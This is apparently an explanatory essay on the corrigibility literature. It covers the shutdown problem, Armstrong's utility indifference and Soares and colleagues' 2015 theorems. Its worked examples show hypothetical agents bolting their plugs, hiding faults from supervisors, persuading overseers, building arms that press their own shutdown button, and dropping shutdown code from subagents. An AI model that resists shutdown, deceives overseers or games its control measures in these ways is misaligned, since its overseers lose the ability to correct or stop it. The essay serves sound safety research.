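# How formal definitions of corrigibility were found to miss what their designers intended

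## What did designers want from a corrigible system?

Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Since 2010, researchers have tried to define this property mathematically so that someone could prove a given design has it. Several proposals came with valid proofs, but critics, and sometimes the proposers themselves, then found that a system could satisfy the formal definition and still do something nobody wanted, such as rig its own shutdown button. Judging those failures requires knowing what the designers wanted before they wrote any formulas.

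Discussions of corrigibility usually start with *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a short workshop paper by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, and one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper introduced the notion, and MIRI's release announcement, *New paper*, called corrigibility a new problem area. *Corrigibility* reasons that programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly on the first try. This hardly mattered with the software of the time, because anyone who found a bug could stop the program and edit it, but a system that can plan around its programmers is harder to fix.

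The designers took their example of a goal going wrong from hardware. In 2002, two engineers, Bird and Layzell, used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillations from nearby computers. It met the specification as written, but the engineers had wanted a circuit that generated the signal itself.

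### Why an ordinary agent resists shutdown

Most of this work concerns an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent assigns each outcome a number, called the outcome's utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Using a single scale lets the agent trade one goal off against another. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a machine that should play both chess and checkers, and so needs some way to weigh one game against the other. A theorem that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern supports the model by showing that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.

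Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games would resist being unplugged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 100 games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and that it puts the chance of unplugging at one half. If it leaves the plug alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 wins. If it bolts the plug to the wall, it loses the time to win 2 games but cuts the chance of unplugging to 5%, so it expects 0.95 × 98 = 93.1 wins. The robot therefore bolts the plug, and would do so even if it lost the time to win 47 games. It does this only because it can't win games while it is off, not because it fears death. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

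The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. If the programmers add checkers to the utility function, the robot will play less chess from then on. The robot evaluates that future with its current function, which counts only chess, so it counts the change as a loss. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is one source for the general claim. Soares and colleagues drew out a further consequence for an agent that maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers had meant to give it a different one, U\*. The agent still ranks actions by U, and letting the programmers install U\* ranks low, so it has a reason to hide the mistake from them.

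Researchers dispute how far the argument reaches. Omohundro himself allows for rare exceptions, since a system facing destruction may accept a change of goals as the lesser loss. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines the opposite worry, that an agent able to rewrite its own code might escape its designers' control by exchanging its goal for an easier one. Gallow raises the most systematic doubts in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asks which choices they would make rational. He finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, but none towards survival as such. He also separates two claims that people often confuse, that something would be useful to have and that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends,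 but he does not try to become one because he would have to give up too much. Likewise, if the chess robot has to give up 48 games for the bolt, the bolt is worth 0.95 × 52 = 49.4, and the robot leaves its plug alone.

Gallow's result weakens the claim that nearly every possible agent will resist being switched off, but the case for studying corrigibility needs only a weaker claim. Designers choose goals that take continued work rather than drawing goals at random, and a machine usually does worse at such goals if it is switched off. If blocking the switch also takes little effort, the machine does better by blocking it. To resist, though, it must know about the switch and be able to interfere with it. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has neither that knowledge nor that ability and shuts down whenever people want it to.

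### The description in words

Against this background Soares and colleagues described what they wanted. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and the description has at least four parts:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
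- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The designers also wanted the agent to have no incentive to resist in the first place. They rejected the approach of writing a utility function that rewards the task and subtracts points for deception, for blocking the button and so on. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers, and loses points only for acts that match a stated definition of deception, has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. Even if it never finds one, its programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to mislead them. The designers compared this approach to repairing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which nobody would do.

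Beyond the four parts, the designers hoped for a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed. *Corrigibility* said that they were not close to formalizing this. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, later raised the possibility that such an attitude has a compact core that doesn't depend on the details of what humans value, and so would be the same if aliens were building the machine. If that is right, a designer could specify corrigibility without first specifying what humans want.

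### Five requirements for a button

For their mathematics the authors chose a much smaller target, the shutdown problem: how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the instruction. The instruction arrives through a button. The designers start with two utility functions. U_N, for normal work, is their first attempt at stating their goals, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets at least these requirements:

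1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The list covers an agent that seeks its own shutdown and asks for useful work, neither of which was in the description in words. It also leaves out parts of that description. It has no general ban on deception. An agent that lies to its programmers to keep them from pressing the button violates the list, but the list doesn't cover lies about anything else. It also doesn't require the agent to repair safety measures, and an agent with no incentive to break the button may still have no incentive to mend it. Nor does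 it preserve the programmers' ability to alter the agent while it runs, since it covers only turning the agent off.

Thornley's later version is narrower still. His agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He notes in a footnote that this omits parts of the 2015 notion, namely repairing the button, letting people modify the agent, and keeping both dispositions through self-modification and the creation of subagents. Each omission makes the problem easier to state and prove things about, but the proofs then establish less about the 2015 notion.

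Soares and colleagues called the button a toy model and said that they did not expect to attach one to a real machine. They studied shutdown as a crude form of correction that was simple enough to analyse. They called the requirements "intuitive" and wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. They also noted that the wording leaves unclear how much time and effort an agent should give up to make its successors obey shutdown commands, if it is "otherwise" to maximize U_N. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site first might keep parts of the agent running for days. The model assumes that someone has already settled such matters inside U_S, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. Other researchers later revised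 the list of requirements.

### The three-step model

The formal setting has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁ from a finite set. The programmers then press the button or leave it, and the agent makes an observation o, which reveals whether they pressed it. The agent then takes a second action a₂. For each first action, the agent assigns a probability p(o ; a₁) to each observation, so its first action can change the chance of a press. Its utility U(a₁, o, a₂) depends on all three steps.

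One solves the model backwards. For each first action and observation, find the second action that makes U largest, and call it A₂(a₁, o). Then choose the first action that maximizes the expected result:

Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)).

In an invented example of the model, a factory robot has three possible first actions. It can work normally, in which case it expects a press with probability 0.5 and gets 10 units of U_N if there is no press. It can hide a fault from its supervisors, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, or fake a fault to alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Hiding and faking take effort, so each leaves only 9 units if there is no press. After a press, the best second action is to shut down, and the designers must decide how many units, c, that is worth. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c for working normally, 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c for hiding a fault, and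 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c for faking one.

| First action | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 5.0 | **10.0** | 15.0 |
| Hide a fault | **8.1** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Fake a fault | 0.9 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

The robot hides the fault if shutdown is worth nothing, and fakes one to get switched off if shutdown is worth 20. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both results, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that they follow from ordinary betting arithmetic, because a gambler will accept a smaller prize if the chance of winning it rises enough. Working normally is the robot's best option at c = 10, where shutdown is worth as much as an undisturbed day's work. Utility indifference, the first of the formal proposals, is based on keeping these two values equal as the agent's prospects change.

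### What counts as a gap

A gap here means a behaviour that a formal definition permits or rewards but that its designers did not want. What the definition permits or rewards is a matter of mathematics, while what the designers wanted is a fact about people that may not be written down. People can therefore use quite different kinds of knowledge to find gaps, as the example of a cleaning contract shows.

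Suppose an office manager pays a cleaner one dollar for every bag of rubbish carried out of the building, and each bag costs the cleaner ten cents. A cleaner who cares only about money will put a single sheet of paper in each bag, because a nearly empty bag earns the same ninety cents as a full one. Anyone can predict this from the terms of payment, but the prediction doesn't show whether the manager minds.

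Now suppose the contract also limits the cleaner to twenty bags a night, with no fine for going over, and the calculation predicts sixty. A clerk who has never met the manager, or a computer program, can compare the prediction with the written limit and report a breach. Neither has to guess what the manager wants, but both still rely on her intentions, because the limit is an intention she has already written down.

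Facts about human behaviour can reveal a gap that cannot be found from the documents alone. Suppose the contract forbids throwing away client files, and the cleaner removes only boxes that staff have marked as rubbish. On paper, every file is safe. Then someone watches the staff and finds that about one in fifty of the boxes they mark holds files, because they sometimes mark the wrong box. The observer has used a model of human behaviour, which is an account of what people do, including how often they make mistakes. The model does not need to include what people want, because the contract's ban already establishes that discarding files is bad.

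Finally, the cleaner might carry out twenty full bags, none of them containing a file, and leave them in the neighbour's doorway. No clause mentions doorways, but the manager and most people who heard the story would object at once, because they know what an office hires a cleaner for. Their judgment draws on a model of human intentions, an account of what people want, including what they have not written down. Of the four discoveries, only this one clearly needs such a model.

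The knowledge needed to identify a gap can depend on which document a critic checks against. Suppose an agent notices that its shutdown button has rusted through, tells nobody and carries on working. None of the five requirements obliges it to report the damage, so a critic who has only that list must appeal to what the designers would have wanted. A critic who also has the four-part description can find the breach by checking the text alone, because it includes a line about repairing safety measures or reporting the damage.

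## What did the first readers of utility indifference object to?

The factory robot worked normally when its designers made shutdown worth as much as an undisturbed day's work. With a real system, they would not know what value to give shutdown, because they would not know how much the agent expected to gain by carrying on. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed computing that value from the agent's own utility function. Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote *Corrigibility*, set out the idea in a five-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute and posted a version on the online forum LessWrong, where readers looked for ways it could fail.

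### Explosives that the agent ignores

Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the machine if it turns against people. A capable machine can foresee this, so it will first take control of the explosives or the person. In a later post, *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong illustrated the general problem with an apple tree. If people test an AI's obedience by forbidding it to eat the apples, an intelligent AI will recognise the test and leave the apples alone until it has power over the people. In the explosives example, he wanted a machine that would not adapt its behaviour around that one countermeasure.

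In his forum post, if the machine defects and leaves the observer alone, its revolt has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. If it also takes control of the observer, the chance of failure rises to 2% because the plan has more parts. When the observer presses the button, a quantum measurement X determines whether the explosives go off (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Suppose that X = 1 has a probability of 0.99, and that the machine values being in control at 100, ordinary cooperation at 50 and a failed revolt at 0 (these values are invented).

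| Plan | Expected utility if destruction is worth 0 | Expected utility if destruction is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Defect and control the observer | **98** | 98 |
| Defect and leave the observer alone | 0.99 | **99** |

The machine takes control of the observer if its own destruction is worth nothing to it. If destruction is worth as much as success, the machine doesn't take control, and the explosives destroy it with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%.

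Making the machine indifferent to the explosives does not make it any more loyal. Armstrong agreed with a reader that the explosives then no longer serve as a threat, only as a last resort. A machine that valued cooperation at 98.5 would have cooperated before the change but would defect after it. Armstrong suggested adding a second, separate set of explosives to which the machine is not indifferent.

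The designers in this example can set the value of destruction by hand because they know that a successful defection is worth 100. In practice they would not know this utility, and Armstrong notes that if they did, they would immediately set it to zero or minus infinity. He therefore needed a correction that works even when nobody understands the utility function.

### Grouping worlds by their history

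Armstrong first tried adding a constant to the utilities of all possible worlds in which X = 1, so that their average matched the average where X = 0. Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could undo this match. Armstrong later illustrated the flaw with an agent that might have a backup copy of itself. The agent does not mind being destroyed if it has a backup, but values survival at 2 and destruction at 0 if it has none. The four possible worlds are equally likely.

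| World | Original utility | First attempt | Corrected by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup, X = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No backup, X = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No backup, X = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The averages are 2 for X = 0 and 1 for X = 1, so the first attempt adds 1 to both worlds where X = 1. The agent is indifferent as long as it doesn't know whether it has a backup. It prefers survival by 2 to 1 if it learns that it has no backup, and destruction by 3 to 2 if it learns that it has one.

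The report solves this by comparing only worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E be a group of such worlds, E1 the part of the group where X = 1, and E0 the part where X = 0. Write u for the original utility function, U(E1) for the average of u over E1, weighted by probability, and U(E0) for the average over E0. The new utility function v is:

- v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E1) + U(E0) for a world ω in E1;
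- v(ω) = u(ω) for every other world, including worlds where X never takes place.

In the group without a backup, U(E1) = 0 and U(E0) = 2, so the world where the agent is destroyed gets 0 − 0 + 2 = 2. The group with a backup needs no correction. The proof that this works in general takes two lines, with p standing for the probability that X = 1:

Average of v over E1 = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).

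Expected v over E = p · U(E0) + (1 − p) · U(E0) = U(E0).

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it. Nothing the agent learns before X can restore its preference, because that evidence either fits every world in E or rules them all out.

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that p would stay constant. He also worried that an agent might work out the result in advance. If it became certain that X would be 1, the worlds in E0 would have probability zero, and calculating their average would mean dividing zero by zero.

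Some readers doubted that anyone could apply the correction. One argued that designers would have to know the utility function to filter it, and that if they knew it, they wouldn't need to. Armstrong answered that designers can know what a function is without foreseeing the outcomes it will lead to, and that the correction requires very little understanding of the function. In his report, however, he concedes that people probably couldn't sort possible worlds into the right groups, and that leaving the job to the AI could be dangerous.

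### Acting as if X will be 0

Another reader, who had trouble picturing what the corrected agent would do, found a second way to build it. The designers leave the utility function alone and change the agent's beliefs, giving every world with X = 1 a probability of zero and scaling up the probabilities of the worlds with X = 0 to compensate. This agent makes the same choices as Armstrong's, because both value a group of worlds E at U(E0). Armstrong's agent therefore acts as if it were certain that X will be 0. Armstrong agreed, but he preferred to adjust the utilities because an agent with altered beliefs might work out that people had tampered with them, or might see an event it considered impossible.

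The reader then used this result to criticize the explosives example. Armstrong had expected that a machine that wanted to defect would do so without regard for the observer. But a machine that ignores one set of explosives still has a reason not to alarm the observer, who could call someone at the power plant or press another button that the machine doesn't know about. The reader thought the machine would appear completely cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure, and that by then its indifference to the explosives would hardly matter. Armstrong accepted most of this. He hoped the machine might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time, and he said the explosives were not the ideal example. He thought indifference might be more useful for a question-answering system that should not care what effect its answers have.

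This objection doesn't affect the proof, since the machine really is indifferent to X. The reader had noticed that alarmed people will try more than one thing. Armstrong says at the start of his report that he wants people to be able to destroy the machine before it defects.

In a later discussion of the report, one reader suggested that an agent that acted as though its explosives would never go off might also give everyone a button that destroys it, since this would make people feel safer and, by the agent's calculation, have no downside. Armstrong replied that he would make the agent indifferent only to one specific quantum event in one specific device. The reader answered that the agent might then move its hardware away from that device, or upload itself to the internet for more computing power. An indifferent agent would not do this to escape the explosives, but it would have no reason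 under v to stay near them either.

Another reader pointed out that the agent might start flying aircraft or operating nuclear plants after it knew that people were about to blow it up. Armstrong agreed that this would be an untidy shutdown, but said it was still better than letting the machine take over. No condition in the report rules the behaviour out. The reader recognised the problem by knowing that people don't want a reactor to lose its operator without warning, which Armstrong hadn't written down.

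### The lottery plan

The most technical objection came from a reader who thought the corrected agent would arrange its own death. Suppose the agent can play a lottery with a 99% chance of losing 1 unit of utility and a 1% chance of winning 99. The lottery is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as not playing. If the agent plays and also arranges for something to kill it if it loses, it survives only in the worlds where it has won. If the correction makes death worth as much as survival, then death is also worth 99, which makes the whole plan worth 99.

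Armstrong first replied that dying after a loss is worth the same as losing and surviving, so the agent can't gain by dying. The reader then proposed a version designed to put the wins and losses in the same group. The agent builds a helper that plays a lottery drawn at 11 p.m., tries to kill the agent if the ticket loses, and otherwise deposits the winnings at 1 a.m. The agent then stops observing the world. At midnight it learns whether anyone tried to kill it, and the reader treated this news as X.

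Armstrong's forum post grouped worlds by what the agent could observe before X. This agent observes nothing before X, so the reader put all of its worlds in a single group E. Within that group, X = 0 only if the ticket won, so U(E0) is 99. If losing and dying has an original utility of −1, the correction changes it to −1 − (−1) + 99 = 99. Any other value for death would cancel out in the same way. The plan is therefore worth 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 99 = 99, and the agent prefers it to not playing. This means the agent goes out of its way to die, so it is not indifferent to dying.

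Armstrong answered that the reader had redefined X. In his proposal, X is a specific quantum measurement inside the detonator. The helper can only activate the detonator, and by then the ticket has already lost. The agent is then almost certainly destroyed, but in the rare case where X = 0 it survives with a losing ticket, so U(E0) is −1. If the ticket wins, nobody activates the detonator, the measurement never takes place, and the win keeps its original value of 99. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, which is no better than staying out of the lottery.

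The reader agreed and withdrew the objection, explaining that part of the confusion came from defining the groups by the agent's observations, but most came from not reading the text around the formulas carefully enough. Armstrong admitted that he had forgotten why he had included some things in the formalism and left others out.

### When X is an ordinary button

The reply is correct for the system Armstrong defined, and a lemma in his report helps to explain why. Under the lemma, an agent that can't yet tell several histories apart may apply a single correction to all of them and remain indifferent. The proof assumes that X is independent of everything that happened before it. If a quantum measurement happens whether the ticket wins or loses, winning tickets are equally common in the worlds where X = 1 and the worlds where X = 0, so even an agent that observes nothing can't concentrate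 its losses in the worlds with one value of X.

A button that people press lacks this independence, because the agent can affect their reasons for pressing it or build a helper that presses it for them. Suppose that X = 1 now means that someone or something presses the button, and that the helper presses it whenever the ticket loses. How well the correction works then depends on how the designers group the worlds.

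The designers could group worlds by their complete history up to the moment of the press. They would then compare a world where the ticket lost and the helper pressed the button with worlds where the ticket lost and the helper reached for the button but failed to press it. If the helper fails even one time in a thousand, such worlds exist, U(E0) is −1, and the plan is again worth about 0. If the helper never fails, there are no worlds to compare with, and the designers would have to divide by zero, which Armstrong wanted to avoid.

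They could instead group worlds more coarsely, by what the agent itself has done. Many worlds then have no press, but all of those worlds contain a winning ticket, so the plan is worth 99 again. Soares and colleagues, whose 2015 paper replaced X with a shutdown button, raised the lottery objection again with a coin-toss example.

### An agent that rewrites itself

The reader with the lottery plan also claimed that an agent free to modify itself would get rid of its indifference. Armstrong raises a similar worry in his report. An agent that expects to achieve the goals of u better by adopting another function u′ will switch to u′, and u′ might not make it indifferent.

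Armstrong calls the correction F, so that v = F(u). Applying F a second time changes nothing, because the averages already match. Any utility function that F leaves unchanged is indifferent to X, so designers can check for indifference whenever the agent rewrites itself. Armstrong thought that an agent would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, but he did not claim to have proved it. For example, if somebody vowed to blow up every AI with an indifferent utility function, the agent would have a reason to adopt one that was not indifferent. He noted on the forum that indifferent agents also have weaknesses that other agents lack, so they might lose out in competition. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted the 2010 idea for agents whose utility functions are supposed to change.

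A rewritten agent could also pass the check and still defeat the check's purpose. F alters utilities only in worlds where X happens. The agent might raise the value it places on defecting in all the other worlds, where nobody activates the detonator, and F would leave the new utility function unchanged.

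## Why did the 2015 proof leave an incentive to press the button?

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's correction to an ordinary shutdown button and proved that an agent with the corrected utility function would give up nothing to change the chance of the button being pressed. They also showed in the same paper that such an agent might build a machine to press its own button. Both results are correct, and the second follows from the first.

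### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose U_S gives c units for shutting down and fewer for anything else. After a press, the size of c makes no difference. An agent that gets 1 for shutting down and 0 for refusing will choose the same way as one that gets 1,001 and 1,000, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how it ranks the options. Before the press, however, the agent compares U_S with U_N, so the constant determines whether it prefers the button to be pressed.

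In the factory example, hiding a fault lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, faking one raises it to 0.9, and either trick cuts the value of an undisturbed day from 10 units to 9. Hiding a fault beats normal work if

0.9 × 9 + 0.1c > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, which means c < 7.75.

Faking a fault beats normal work if

0.1 × 9 + 0.9c > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, which means c > 10.25.

Theorem 1 generalizes the first result. If an action lowers the chance of a press at some loss of U_N, the agent prefers that action whenever c is below a certain threshold. To find the threshold, the proof starts with the trick's value without a press (9). It then subtracts the loss from the trick (1), multiplied by the chance that normal work goes undisturbed (0.5) and divided by how much the trick raises that chance (0.4). This gives 9 − 1.25 = 7.75. Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for actions that raise the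 chance of a press. Soares and colleagues called the behaviour in Theorem 2 potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm until the programmers press it.

The robot works normally if c lies between the two thresholds, but the range narrows as the robot loses less by manipulation. If each trick loses it 0.1 units instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. If the tricks lose it nothing, c has to be exactly 10, the value of an undisturbed day.

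Designers who knew that figure could set c to match it, but good or bad luck would soon change the figure. Suppose c is 10 and a new machine raises the value of an undisturbed day to 30. Normal work is then worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, but hiding a fault is worth 0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 10 = 27.1, so the robot resists shutdown. If a breakdown instead lowers the value of the day to 2, normal work is worth 6 and faking a fault is worth 9.1, so the robot seeks shutdown.

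### The correction term

Soares and colleagues replaced the fixed reward with one that changes with the agent's prospects. They also allowed U_S to depend on the agent's first action as well as its last, so that designers can penalize an agent for having built something that won't stop. The combined function is:

- U = U_N if nobody presses the button;
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone presses it.

Write v_N(a₁) for the average of U_N over the cases without a press, weighted by how likely each is after the first action a₁. Write v_S(a₁) for the average of U_S over the cases with a press. The correction term is

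f(a₁) = v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁).

The first part is a bonus meant to compensate the agent for the work it loses by shutting down. The second part is a penalty that subtracts what the agent expected to gain from U_S, so that it has no reason to try to get the button pressed.

By the time the agent chooses its last action, it has already taken the first, so f is a fixed number that adds the same amount to every option. The definition therefore isn't circular, though it looks that way because the averages depend on the agent's last action, which depends on U, which contains f. Since f doesn't affect the last choice, the agent picks whatever U_S ranks highest after a press. This result, Theorem 3, satisfies the first requirement, that the agent should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.

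Theorem 4 follows by the same cancellation as Armstrong's 2010 proof. With a press, the agent expects v_S(a₁) + f(a₁), which equals v_N(a₁), the utility it expects without a press. Its expected utility is therefore v_N(a₁), however likely a press is. For the factory robot, normal work is now worth 10 and each trick is worth 9, whatever the trick does to the chance of a press. This remains true after the new machine arrives or the old one breaks down, because f changes along with v_N.

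This appears to satisfy requirements 2 and 3, which forbid any incentive to prevent or cause a press. Theorems 1 and 2 expressed those incentives precisely as a willingness to lose some U_N to make a press less or more likely. An agent with the corrected function won't give up any U_N for either purpose. Theorem 4 also gives the agent no reason to avoid a trick that loses no U_N, but the requirements forbid only an incentive to manipulate.

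### A coin and an arm

Soares and colleagues then let the agent observe how a coin lands as well as whether anyone presses the button. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can just watch the coin, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Suppose people press the button one time in ten for reasons unrelated to the coin. This figure is invented, and the result doesn't depend on it.

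| Case | U_N | Probability if the agent watches | Probability if it builds the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No press, heads | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No press, tails | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Press, heads | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Press, tails | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

By Theorem 4, the value of each plan is the average of U_N over the cases without a press. If the agent watches, the chance of heads given no press is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, that chance is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0) = 1, so the plan is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which raises the chance of a press from 10% to 55%.

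The arm doesn't affect the coin, which lands heads half the time under either plan. Averaged over all four cases, U_N is 5 whether or not the agent builds the arm. Building the arm gains the extra 5 units when the agent divides by the probability of no press. That division discards the cases with a press and treats the rest as the only possibilities, so the agent can use the arm to change which coin landings count towards the average.

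When the button is pressed, the bonus in f then gives the agent the same inflated average. Soares and colleagues describe the bonus as compensation for the utility the agent would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. Suppose the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. If the arm had jammed, the coin would still have shown tails and the agent would have got nothing, so fair compensation would be 0. The formula gives 10 because it averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the coin lands heads in all of them.

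The proof of Theorem 4 is correct, but v_N means something different there than in Theorems 1 and 2. In those theorems, the agent observes only whether someone presses the button, so there is a single case without a press, and v_N is the value of that case. In Theorem 4 there can be many such cases, and v_N is their average. An agent can raise this average without improving any of the cases, by getting the button pressed in the worst ones. The arm therefore counts as a gain in U_N, and the theorem rules out only attempts to influence the button that count as a loss.

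Comparing two arms makes the limit of the theorem easier to see. One arm presses the button when a coin lands tails, and the other presses it when the coin lands heads. Nobody else touches the button, so it is pressed half the time under either plan. Yet the agent values the first plan at 10 and the second at 0. It is indifferent to how often the button is pressed, as the theorem guarantees, but it still cares whether the press comes on heads or tails.

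This is called managing the news, which means trying to change one's evidence as if that would change the facts behind it. Soares and colleagues took the phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 against evidential decision theory, a theory that ranks actions by how good a sign each one is. They described their agent's behaviour only as reminiscent of that theory. The resemblance is partial, because the decision to build an arm is no sign of how a fair coin will land, and a follower of the theory who cared only about U_N would have no reason to build one. The problem comes from the correction term, which introduces the assumption that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened without the press, might replace the conditional average, but they left the idea to future work.

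### Worse cases than the coin

The plan resembles the 2010 lottery objection, which Armstrong could answer because his agent had no influence over the quantum measurement. With a button, the agent can use the plan on outcomes much less likely than heads. Suppose the factory robot can take a safe job worth 9 units, or gamble on a job that yields 10 units one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. Under U_N, the gamble is worth 0.01. If the robot can arrange for the button to be pressed after every failure, the gamble is worth 10 under the corrected function, so the robot turns down the safe job and ends up switched off 999 times in a thousand.

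Even a robot that can't reach its button could commit itself to wrecking the stock whenever a gamble fails, so that the supervisors would press the button for it. Soares and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it brings back the deliberate harm they had worried about under Theorem 2.

The agent also has a reason to prevent some presses. In the coin example, if someone else has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button goes unpressed only on tails. Leaving the arm alone is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5, so the agent removes it.

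People can have the same effect as that arm. Suppose the robot has an even chance of discovering a faster method that would raise its output from 10 units to 20. The method alarms the supervisors, who will press the button if they see it in use. The button stays unpressed only if the robot makes no discovery, so v_N is 10. If the robot first persuades the supervisors that such methods are harmless, v_N rises to 15, so the robot would give up almost 5 units of output to persuade them. The designers don't trust U_N, and a result that scores very high on U_N may be exactly the kind people need to stop.

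### Machines that ignore the button

Theorem 6 concerns the fourth requirement, that an agent should have an incentive to build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. It can include code that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, but writing that code takes a little time.

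Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project is worth 99.9 units with the code and 100 without it. The designers have foreseen the danger, so their U_S subtracts a million units if the machines keep running after a press.

| | v_N | v_S | f = v_N − v_S | Value after a press, v_S + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the halting code | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Without the halting code | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | **100** |

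The agent leaves the code out. Its penalty for the runaway machines is a million units, but f rises by slightly more than a million, which more than cancels the penalty. A penalty of a billion would give the same result. In general, if one action is better than another by any amount under v_N, the agent takes it, however much worse it is under v_S. Theorem 6 follows directly from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent's expected utility is v_N alone.

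The agent still satisfies Theorem 3, because after the press it does whatever U_S ranks highest among its remaining options, but by then it may have no way to stop the machines. Similarly, if the agent can rewrite its own program to run slightly faster by dropping its shutdown routine, it will. Even if the routine doesn't slow it down, the agent has no reason to keep it.

Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be harder to repair than the coin example. Counterfactual reasoning might correct a bonus that is too large, but here the bonus is the right size, because the project would have been worth 100 units without a press. The failure arises because the method balances the two cases by compensating the agent for everything it loses in a shutdown. They add that an agent that behaved exactly like a U_N maximizer before the press would also leave out the code, so the fourth and fifth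 requirements are in tension. They say that a different version of indifference, developed in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), avoids this failure but still leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and to accept bad gambles.

### The minus sign

Arbital's article on utility indifference traces the same failure to a minus sign, and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. In the article, the correction is a number θ (theta) added to the shutdown utility. In the terms used here, θ is the highest expected U_N the agent could obtain minus the highest expected U_S it could obtain. Because U_S has a minus sign in θ, anything that damages the agent's prospects under U_S makes θ larger. The article therefore warns designers never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

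The argument concerns an agent that makes a series of choices and so has to calculate θ more than once. Before the construction project begins, the best available U_N is 100 and the best available U_S is 0, so θ is 100. If the agent judges its plans by this θ, a button press with runaway machines is worth −1,000,000 + 100 = −999,900, and the agent writes the halting code. But it can foresee that a later version of itself will calculate a new θ, which will offset the damage. The present agent doesn't approve of that, so it has a reason to prevent the recalculation. If it succeeds, θ becomes a fixed reward, and the robot's problem with good and bad luck returns.

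Designers could instead write the recalculation into the utility function, so that the agent judges each future by the θ it would have in that future. The agent then no longer disagrees with its later self, but it behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function and does not preserve the shutdown routine. This happens in Theorem 6, where f depends on the first action.

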